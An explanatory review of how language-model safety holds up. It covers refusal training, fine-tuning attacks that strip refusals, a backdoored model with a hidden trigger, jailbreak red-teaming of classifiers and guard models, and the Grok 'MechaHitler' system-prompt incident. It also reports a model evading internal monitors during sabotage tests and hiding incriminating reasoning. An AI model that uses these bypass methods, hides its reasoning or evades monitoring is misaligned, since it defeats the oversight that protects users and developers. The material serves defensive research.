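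Successful jailbreaks avoided this change. Their activations resembled those of safe inputs, and ΔW affected them about as little as it affected safe inputs. Some used operations that the researchers had deliberately left out of the safety data, so these results support mismatched generalisation more directly than tests on commercial chatbots can. Increasing ΔW made the model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without making it worse on safe inputs. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and weight changes in Llama-2 and Llama-3, but their most detailed evidence comes from the artificial language.

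Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether developers could protect the part of a model changed by safety training and train the rest freely, as might be possible if a small change to the weights produces refusals. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each new update that lay along those directions improved maths and increased harmfulness more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Training seems to have a strong effect along those directions whatever it teaches.

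The researchers next mixed harmful examples into the maths data at a rate of 20%, then removed the part of the resulting update that lay along the same directions. This made the model less harmful but also worse at maths, and it worked no better than removing random directions. They found no set of directions, in the weights or the activations, that was specific to safety.

This result is compatible with the clusters that Jain and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Two groups of activations can have different averages, and so form clusters, while varying along many of the same directions. A model can therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without having a separate safety component that developers could lock.

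A model can also answer a harmful request that it correctly identifies as harmful. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, describe "refusal-escape directions", small changes to an input that move the model from refusing towards answering while it still identifies the request as harmful. If refusal depended only on how harmful the request appeared to the model, no such directions would exist.

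Chen and colleagues prove that some of these directions come from the network's basic design, such as the steps that rescale activations. The parts of the model that do most of its processing would have to cancel these directions out, but those parts also produce helpful answers, so there may be a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The proof depends on assumptions about how the model represents harm. It also assumes the input can vary smoothly, whereas a user can only change whole tokens.

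### How later training weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot for their own purposes, such as answering in a house style. This can accidentally weaken the chatbot's refusals, because they depend on the same weights as its other behavior. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over widely used, harmless datasets. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies. The figures show the share of replies with the worst possible score.

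| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (tasks about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Training with larger steps or smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

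Deliberate attacks did far more damage. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 91.8% of the test instructions, up from 1.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 80.0%. Both developers had worked extensively on post-training, but this small amount of further training undid most of its effect on refusals.

One explanation is shallow alignment. If safety training mostly makes a small change to the opening of a response, a small change in the other direction can remove it. In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with harmful examples and found that it changed the model's first few tokens most. Six updates to the weights raised the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

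Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always have such a large effect. In the same study, training models to summarise conversations raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama-2, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Gemma. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three small models to medicine, law and finance. In the models with safety training, harmful compliance rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise, 10.3 points, was in Gemma-2 2B after medical training. These models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the method trained only a set of new weights less than 0.5% the size of the model, so the results may not carry over to larger models or full retraining.

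Paramkusham also found a measurement error that could mislead other researchers. The scoring program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but it recognised only straight apostrophes. One model used curly ones, so the program counted many of its refusals as harmful answers. This inflated the model's attack success rate several times over and made its safety training appear to have collapsed.

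### What makes refusals last

One approach is to protect the opening of the reply during later training. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss so that it limits how far the first five tokens can move from the original model's predictions. The update for each token gets a weight:

w = 2σ(β · log[π_aligned(y) / π(y)])

Here π_aligned(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original safety-trained model and the model being fine-tuned give the token, and σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in the reward model. The weight starts at 1. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as before, the weight falls to about 0.02 at β = 2, the value used for tokens two to five, so further training barely affects that token. At β = 0.1, the value used for tokens after the fifth, the weight is still about 0.89.

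With this protection, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose to only 3.2% after it was trained to summarise conversations, compared with 23.4% without the protection, and it learned the task almost as well. The protection hindered learning more in school maths, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. It also reduced the success rate of the attack with harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. But it works only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use it, or if a company runs the fine-tuning and can require it.

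Refusals can also wear off faster when later training data resembles the original safety data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests this by training versions of Llama-2 on safety examples that were more or less similar to a later task. After training on that task, the high-similarity versions were up to 10.33 percentage points more vulnerable than the low-similarity ones. The paper suggests that safety training on a narrow range of examples makes refusals easier to overwrite with more data of the same kind. A company that offers fine-tuning could use this finding to choose a starting model for each task, but it would need access to the safety data.

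The wording of refusals may also affect how long safety training lasts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, noticed that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while its replies to ordinary instructions varied far more. They suspected that models learn a stock refusal like any other fixed sentence, without connecting it to the content of the request. In a test, models learned a fixed refusal and an unrelated fixed sentence about equally fast. The fixed refusal also produced training updates roughly eight times as large as those from replies written for each request, a sign that it fitted poorly with what the model would otherwise have said.

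The researchers then trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They taught some versions to give stock refusals and others to explain why the particular request was harmful. They then trained all the versions further on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful replies before and after this further training.

| Base model | Stock refusals | Replies specific to the request |
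|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Every model ended up safer with specific replies than with stock refusals, but much of this advantage was there before the further training began. Safety did last better in Llama-3, where the rate of harmful replies rose by 25.5 percentage points with specific replies and 38.0 with stock refusals. For Mistral the rises were nearly equal, and for Qwen the rise was slightly larger with specific replies. The results are stronger evidence that better refusals make a model safer than that they help its safety survive later training. In all three models, most harmful requests still got a harmful reply after the further training.

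Recovery training was also unreliable here. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with stock refusals, Qwen and Llama-3 gave more harmful replies than with stock refusals alone, both before and after the further training. The researchers suggest that showing a model the start of a harmful answer can teach it to write one. Qi and colleagues may have had better results because they applied the method to a model that already refused reliably.

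Repeating safety data during later training also has mixed results. It partly protected GPT-3.5 Turbo, as described above, but Paramkusham found that it raised harmful compliance in the small models by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The safety data for GPT-3.5 Turbo consisted of refusals of harmful instructions, while the data for the small models consisted of replies that people had preferred when comparing two. A preferred reply is only the better of the two and may not be a refusal.

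### What open release does to each safeguard

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model. This affects trained refusals and guardrails differently.

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | In a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users cannot change them unless the developer offers fine-tuning | Come with the weights, but further training can remove them |
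| System prompt | The developer or operator writes it | The person running the model can rewrite or delete it |
| Input and output filters | The developer can require them for every request | Stay on the developer's servers |
| Account review | The developer can restrict or ban an account | The developer sees no conversations |

DeepSeek's risk control system does not come with R1's weights. A developer can publish a guard model too, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but cannot make anyone run it. The developer cannot fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

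Shallow alignment matters more when people run the model themselves, because they control how its replies begin and how it samples them. They can get past the opening words, which safety training mainly protects, without retraining the model. A chat service can withhold that control, although some companies have let developers write the start of a reply.

A company can also keep the weights private and let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The company can then check the training data, add safety examples and test the result before anyone uses it. In 2023 these checks were weak. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI's system flagged none of their 100 harmful examples, though GPT-4 flagged all 100 when they used it as a judge. Neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged a second dataset, which contained nothing openly harmful. Fine-tuning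 on that dataset still removed most of the model's refusals.

Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. The researchers trained one version to behave well unless a hidden trigger appeared in the request. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test instructions without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it. An output filter on the company's servers would still check this model's answers, because fine-tuning the chatbot does not change the filter.

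Trained refusals are still useful in an open model because they work by default for everyone who doesn't want to remove them. A small company that builds a homework helper on a downloaded model may add no filters of its own, so the trained refusals could be its only safeguard. If the company fine-tunes the model on thousands of harmless lessons, it needs to test the refusals again before pupils use the helper.

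## Which stops more attacks: training, guardrails or both?

A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 has only its trained refusals, while the company's own service adds a guardrail made up of a keyword list and a reviewing model. DeepSeek gave both versions the same test questions. Only the guardrail differed, so the difference in results shows what it adds.

### DeepSeek's models with and without a second check

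*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the tests. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk, from illegal gambling to academic cheating, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 across the two languages. For a second test, they attached these questions at random to prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o labelled each answer as unsafe, safe or rejected. A safe answer had to be relevant and acknowledge the ethical risks in the question. DeepSeek ran the same tests on V3, which it built on the same base model as R1.

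| | Plain questions, unsafe | Plain questions, rejected | Jailbreaks, unsafe | Jailbreaks, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The risk control system removed about two thirds of the unsafe answers to plain questions and roughly 95% of those to jailbreaks. With the system on, both models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions. The keyword list may explain this. V3 reviews only conversations that match the list, and the extra text in a jailbreak contains more words that could match. The results by topic fit this explanation. R1's unsafe answers fell by 77% on illegal activity, where requests tend to use predictable words, but by only 54% on discrimination.

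V3 resisted jailbreaks far better than R1 before the second check was added. The check reduced the gap in unsafe answers from almost 50 percentage points to two. But with the check in place, V3 gave safe, relevant answers to 51% of the jailbreak prompts and R1 to only 8%, so the usefulness of their answers still depended on the models' training.

The templates were fixed, so the test doesn't show how the system would cope with an attacker who sees which answers are blocked and adjusts the prompt. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human reviewers on over 95% of a sample. That is good enough to confirm a fall from 85.9% to 4.3%, but not to rank 4.3% against 2.3%. Its labels also don't show whether an unsafe answer was accurate or detailed enough to help anyone. And since every question touched on some risk, the rejection rates don't measure how often the system blocks ordinary requests.

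DeepSeek also tested R1 on the questions translated into 50 languages, and risk control raised its overall safety score from 74.2% to 85.9%. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 80%, more than R1 did without risk control. On HarmBench, a public test, risk control raised R1's score from 35.0% to 89.3%, but DeepSeek attributes much of the low starting score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

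Tests of finished services provide much less evidence about what training and guardrails each contribute. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the jailbreak prompts and rejected 79.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 26.2% and rejected 21.9%. DeepSeek presumes that o1 had strict external controls, but the results would look the same if o1's own training had produced the refusals.

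### Anthropic's classifiers and the people who attacked them

Sharma and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure the rise in refusals from 14% to over 95%. Claude had the same safety training with and without the classifiers, so the classifiers account for the difference. The jailbreak attempts were all about chemical weapons, and the team had kept them out of the classifiers' training data.

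The people who attacked the earlier prototype had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their pay depended on how many they got. No report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. When the team required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. Anthropic cites 3,000 hours of testing, which is a cautious figure. Its central estimate is 4,720 hours.

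The testers obtained some harmful information, but this did not count as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reasons that a novice who can't check the answers would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making such a weapon. This standard would be too lenient for dangers where one good answer is enough.

One submission at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the reply. A guardrail with a good classifier can therefore still fail because of the code around it.

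People tested a prototype that blocked nearly half of ordinary traffic, so their results showed what a very strict filter could withstand. The more usable version had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic later had people attack classifiers set to block far less ordinary traffic, and these held up less well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as a single attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

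| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier (the final 2026 system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the older type of system got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find these attacks. No attack on the final system did so in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

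The final system has the lowest rate in the table, but that rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If the system were as easy to break as the older type, testers would find an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. Its lead over the two intermediate systems could easily be chance. The evidence that it takes little compute to run is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

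*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two attacks that got past the older classifiers but also made Claude Opus 4 less accurate on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A filter can thus make an attack less useful even when it fails to stop it. Anthropic is worried by the difference between the two figures because it suggests that attackers could find methods that impair the model less.

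The systems in the table guarded different Claude models. Anthropic doubts this affected the comparison much, because it found in its 2025 work that classifier strength mattered most for the strength of the whole system.

### General-purpose guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Most companies would use a ready-made, general-purpose guard model instead of building their own classifiers, as Anthropic did. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as ordinary professional work. The table shows six of the models.

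| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmless prompts allowed (both sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

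Accuracy here covers both catching harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A permissive guard model would therefore be less accurate on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both.

Based on estimates from Young's totals, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, so its decline is real. ShieldGemma-9B caught about a third of the harmful public prompts and between a quarter and a third of the harmful new ones, so most of its apparent decline comes from the change in the mixture of prompts.

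Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's example of a hard-to-detect attack is the question "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many operators would want their chatbot to answer. The new set was small, entirely in English and limited to single messages, and Young puts its margin of error at about 8 percentage points. The guard models may have learned some of the public prompts during training, which would inflate their scores on those prompts, but Young can't prove this from the results.

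Scores on public prompts were a poor guide to performance on new ones. Of the nine models for which Young gives both scores, Qwen3Guard ranked first on the public set but fifth on the new set. Larger guard models weren't reliably better. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was more accurate overall than the 8-billion-parameter version, although it also blocked far more harmless prompts.

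Two of the guard models sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. A service that reads only the guard model's verdict would not show these answers to the user, but it would have no verdict to act on. The operator therefore has to decide in advance whether to block or allow a message that gets no verdict.

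Young tested the guard models by themselves, so a chatbot might still have refused a prompt that one of them missed. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how many attacks get past the guardrail separately from the attack success rate. Young's results concern the first measure. A weak guard model could let many attacks through, yet few would succeed if the chatbot behind it refused most of them.

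### GPT-6 Astra's stronger refusals

OpenAI first strengthened its filters and then the model. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, and these blocked more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated attackers had found. For GPT-6 Astra, it kept these filters and trained the model to resist jailbreaks much better. OpenAI tested the models without their filters on fixed sets of jailbreaks written by other models. The table shows how often each model refused.

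| Subject of the jailbreaks | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe violence | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |

OpenAI had told the attacking models to find prompts that worked on earlier GPT models, so the test itself partly caused the older models' low scores, and the table exaggerates Astra's lead. The table does show that Astra's training helped it resist attacks that had worked on its predecessors, including attacks it had not seen. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns.

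With this improvement, the filters had to catch only 8.5% of the jailbreaks in the cybersecurity test for Astra, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction mattered more for Astra because any attack that got past the filters would be more dangerous. OpenAI judged that, with suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards.

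The extra safety led Astra to refuse more harmless requests, though the increase was small in OpenAI's own tests. In biology, Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both models with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

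Astra's filters also enforce a stricter policy than its training. Unless the user has special access, they block some help that could be used for either defence or attack, such as large-scale automated searches for security flaws. OpenAI measured the difference by having the model write exploits to prove that flaws were real. Security teams do this to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders.

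Training can now provide some of this flexibility too. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts that seem risky. Astra can then refuse more requests from one customer than from another using the same weights, but another part of the system has to identify which accounts to restrict.

OpenAI still found new jailbreaks that got the complete system to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. Four outside testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

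### Why two good layers may not be much better than one

An attack on a chatbot with two layers succeeds only if it gets past both:

P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(filter fails | training fails)

The last term is the share of attacks that the filter misses among those that get past training. Suppose training alone lets through 8% of attacks and the filter alone lets through 5%. If their failures are independent, the filter also misses 5% of the attacks that get past training, so 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of all attacks succeed. If the filter instead misses half of those attacks, 0.08 × 0.5 = 4% succeed, ten times as many.

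Testing each layer separately can't tell us which of these is true. The table shows possible outcomes for 1,000 attacks, using the same two failure rates in each case.

| How the failures overlap | Beat the training | Beat the filter | Beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80 | 50 | 4 |
| The filter misses half of what beats the training | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Everything that beats the filter also beats the training | 80 | 50 | 50 |

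In the last row, the trained refusals stop no attacks that the filter would have missed. The difference matters even more against an attacker who keeps trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 33% if each attempt has a 0.4% chance of succeeding, and 98% if each has a 4% chance.

Comparing results with and without the filter measures the overlap directly. In DeepSeek's tests, the remaining unsafe answers suggest that the second check missed about 34% of R1's unsafe answers to plain questions and 5% of its unsafe answers to jailbreaks. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of the attempts got past the chatbot's own refusals and fewer than 5% got past the whole system, so the classifiers missed at most about 6% of the attempts that reached them.

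These rates may be too optimistic for a chatbot with better training. R1 and Claude refused few of the jailbreaks in these tests, so many of those that reached the filters were easy to catch. A model such as Astra would refuse the easy ones itself, and the rest might be harder for a filter to catch too. DeepSeek's results are only weak evidence of this, because the second check missed about 6% of V3's unsafe answers to jailbreaks and 5% of R1's, and an imperfect judge could easily produce that difference.

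Safety training and guardrails are likely to fail together when they have the same weaknesses. A filter trained on the same harmful examples as the chatbot may miss the same unfamiliar requests, and a filter built from the same base model may misread the same disguised requests. OpenAI therefore keeps Astra's safety training in biology separate from the training of its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". OpenAI does not give a figure for how well this works.

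On about 7,000 exchanges from human testing, Anthropic found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a small external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier used less compute than combining the two external classifiers and stopped more attacks, so the second filter's difference from the first mattered more than its size.

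An output filter can also block a harmful answer when a disguised request fools the chatbot. This is less helpful if the attacker can disguise the answer too.

### Training a model for the filter it will face

The two layers can also affect each other. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a chatbot to produce replies its filter won't block can make the whole system worse. A developer might train a chatbot this way to get fewer refusals.

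If a filter scores each reply from 0 to 1 and blocks those at 0.5 or above, a model trained only to avoid being blocked can learn to write replies that score 0.49. Filters make most of their mistakes near the threshold, where a small error in the score changes the decision. The training would therefore produce more of the replies that the filter misclassifies, so the filter would let some harmful replies through and block some harmless ones.

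Ball and Haupt assume that showing a reply becomes less valuable as its score rises, while blocking it becomes more valuable. If the operator has set the threshold where the two values are equal, the system is least valuable at the threshold and improves, or at least gets no worse, in either direction. Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

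Here u is a reward model's helpfulness score. The second term is 0.01 for a reply that scores 0.49 and 0.45 for one that scores 0.05. It is also 0.45 for a reply that scores 0.95, because the filter can easily block an openly harmful reply.

The experiment used four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, and used Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what the user would see on harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better).

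| Model behind the filter | Harmfulness, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell in all four models, and the slight loss of helpfulness in the largest one could have been due to chance. The smallest model needed the helpfulness term to stay helpful. When Ball and Haupt rewarded that model only for distance from the threshold, its average score on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24, while the three larger models stayed as helpful as before.

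The table compares each model with itself before this training. It doesn't include models trained simply to avoid the filter, so it is stronger evidence for Boundary Guidance than for the criticism of the usual approach. The reward also depends on the filter being there. Apart from helpfulness, it scores a clearly harmful reply as highly as a clearly safe one, so it gives the model no separate incentive to refuse. That would be a problem in an openly released model, which people can run without the filter.

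### Which layer should do most of the work?

Wang and colleagues favour guardrails because they can filter out jailbreaks while leaving the chatbot's original abilities intact. The strongest evidence for relying on guardrails is how much they help when the chatbot's own refusals are weak. DeepSeek's second check and Anthropic's classifiers each stopped most of the jailbreaks that had got past the model, without any change to its weights. An operator can also update a filter as soon as somebody finds a new attack.

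But those results came from well-resourced systems. DeepSeek used a full-sized chat model as its reviewer, and Anthropic trained its classifiers for a narrow subject and had people attack them for thousands of hours. Young's results give much less reason to trust an off-the-shelf general guard model. Even with DeepSeek's effective check, R1 gave safe answers to only 8% of jailbreak prompts, because the model itself rarely produced safe answers to them.

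Better training helps with that problem, since the model can decline the harmful part of a request and still offer something useful. It also protects against harm that nobody asked for. An AI agent might break into a system because that seems the quickest way to finish a legitimate task, and a filter for malicious requests would not catch this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment "the primary lever" against such behaviour, and treats monitoring of its reasoning and actions as an extra layer.

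The case against relying on training is that it can leave large gaps that ordinary use doesn't reveal, and a determined attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Claude refused only 14% of the jailbreaks in Anthropic's test. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, although OpenAI had chosen attacks that worked on earlier models. Astra did much better, but its results come mostly from OpenAI's own tests, and 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks still got past the model.

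Attackers have also broken systems that combined safety training with several filters, so a second layer makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them all. Monitoring can also fail when the threat comes from the model itself. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought would therefore have less evidence to use, even though Astra broke safety restrictions less often in OpenAI's tests.

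## Can a system prompt replace safety training?

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, has relied heavily on system prompts to control its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 a change to Grok's instructions went badly wrong, and a month later xAI published safety results for a model whose refusal policy was in its system prompt.

### What happened in July 2025

Grok has its own app and also replies publicly on Musk's social network, X, when someone tags its account. In early July, xAI added instructions for the X account, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. By the morning of July 8, according to Fortune (2025), users were saying that its answers had shifted to the right.

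Later that day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprompted. xAI stopped Grok's text replies that afternoon. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI published a fuller explanation late that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. A software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had added a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. By experimenting with the instructions, xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its values in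 order to engage the user, and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

### Could a prompt alone have done this?

In *Grok 4*, a post on his programming blog, Simon Willison (2025) first guessed that the published line about politically incorrect claims was to blame. He then added an objection from Ian Bicking, another programmer, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt, since a small change to the instructions can't push other models into racism and Nazism. According to the post, if the prompt did unlock this behaviour, xAI must have taken a much looser approach to safety than other companies.

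Others had similar doubts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his AI newsletter post *No, Grok, No*, was confident that adding the published line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like this. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was the more likely explanation. He compared relying on a system prompt to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape, and would instead prevent hate speech in post-training, or at least run a model that detects it.

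These critics commented before xAI gave its full explanation, so they were judging the wrong instructions. xAI later blamed lines that had never been in its published prompts. Those lines are a more plausible cause, because matching the tone of a hateful post means writing hatefully.

There is also independent evidence that prompts changed Grok's answers considerably. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's developer interface, using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. By July 11 the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, but according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. So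 the prompts had a large effect that xAI could not fully control, though a more conservative answer about taxes is a much smaller change than praise for Hitler.

The model may have changed as well. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a detailed reconstruction of the incident, cites evidence that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model behind the X account that weekend. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who took Musk's posts to mean that xAI was fine-tuning Grok then. But early reports suggested that the private version of Grok did not misbehave as the public account did. That supports xAI's explanation if both ran the same model, which xAI has not confirmed.

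To separate the two explanations, one would have to run each set of instructions on each model, with the same threads from X.

| | Usual instructions | Instructions of July 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok as it was in June | Ordinary replies | Not published |
| Grok as it was on July 8 | Not published | Antisemitic posts |
| Another company's model | Ordinary replies | Not published |

If the June model also produced antisemitic posts under the July 7 instructions, those instructions could explain the incident without a change in training. If another company's model stayed civil under them, Grok's safety training was probably weaker. Outsiders can run part of these tests because xAI disclosed the lines it blamed, but they don't have the weights that Grok ran on that day. It would also help to know how many examples of refusing hateful requests xAI had trained on, and whether it had rewarded Grok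 for matching a user's tone, but little of this is public. CBS News, citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that xAI told the people who rated Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology".

xAI's explanation and Bicking's objection can both be right. If the posts stopped when engineers removed three lines, the lines were necessary. That doesn't make them sufficient, since the same lines might have done little to a model with stronger refusals. The prompt was very probably the trigger, and weak safety training is the most likely reason that it had such an extreme effect, although nobody outside xAI can confirm this.

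### What the Grok 4 model card reports

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes two early problems. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk had said. xAI responded by editing the prompt again, and one new line told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

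xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) describes a system prompt with a short policy of declining requests that show a clear intent to cause serious harm, and a warning about jailbreaks. xAI states that the policy "greatly reduces" harmful answers because the model reasons about it before replying, and that the warning protects against common jailbreaks. With these measures, Grok 4's answer rate on harmful requests in xAI's test was 0.00, and no more than 0.01 when the requests came with a jailbreak.

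Those are very good results, but they don't measure the prompt's effect, because the card's tables give no figures without it. Grok 4 had also been through safety training, and filters rejected some classes of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons. The card describes thousands of test requests in six languages, but xAI later discovered that it had evaluated only the English ones.

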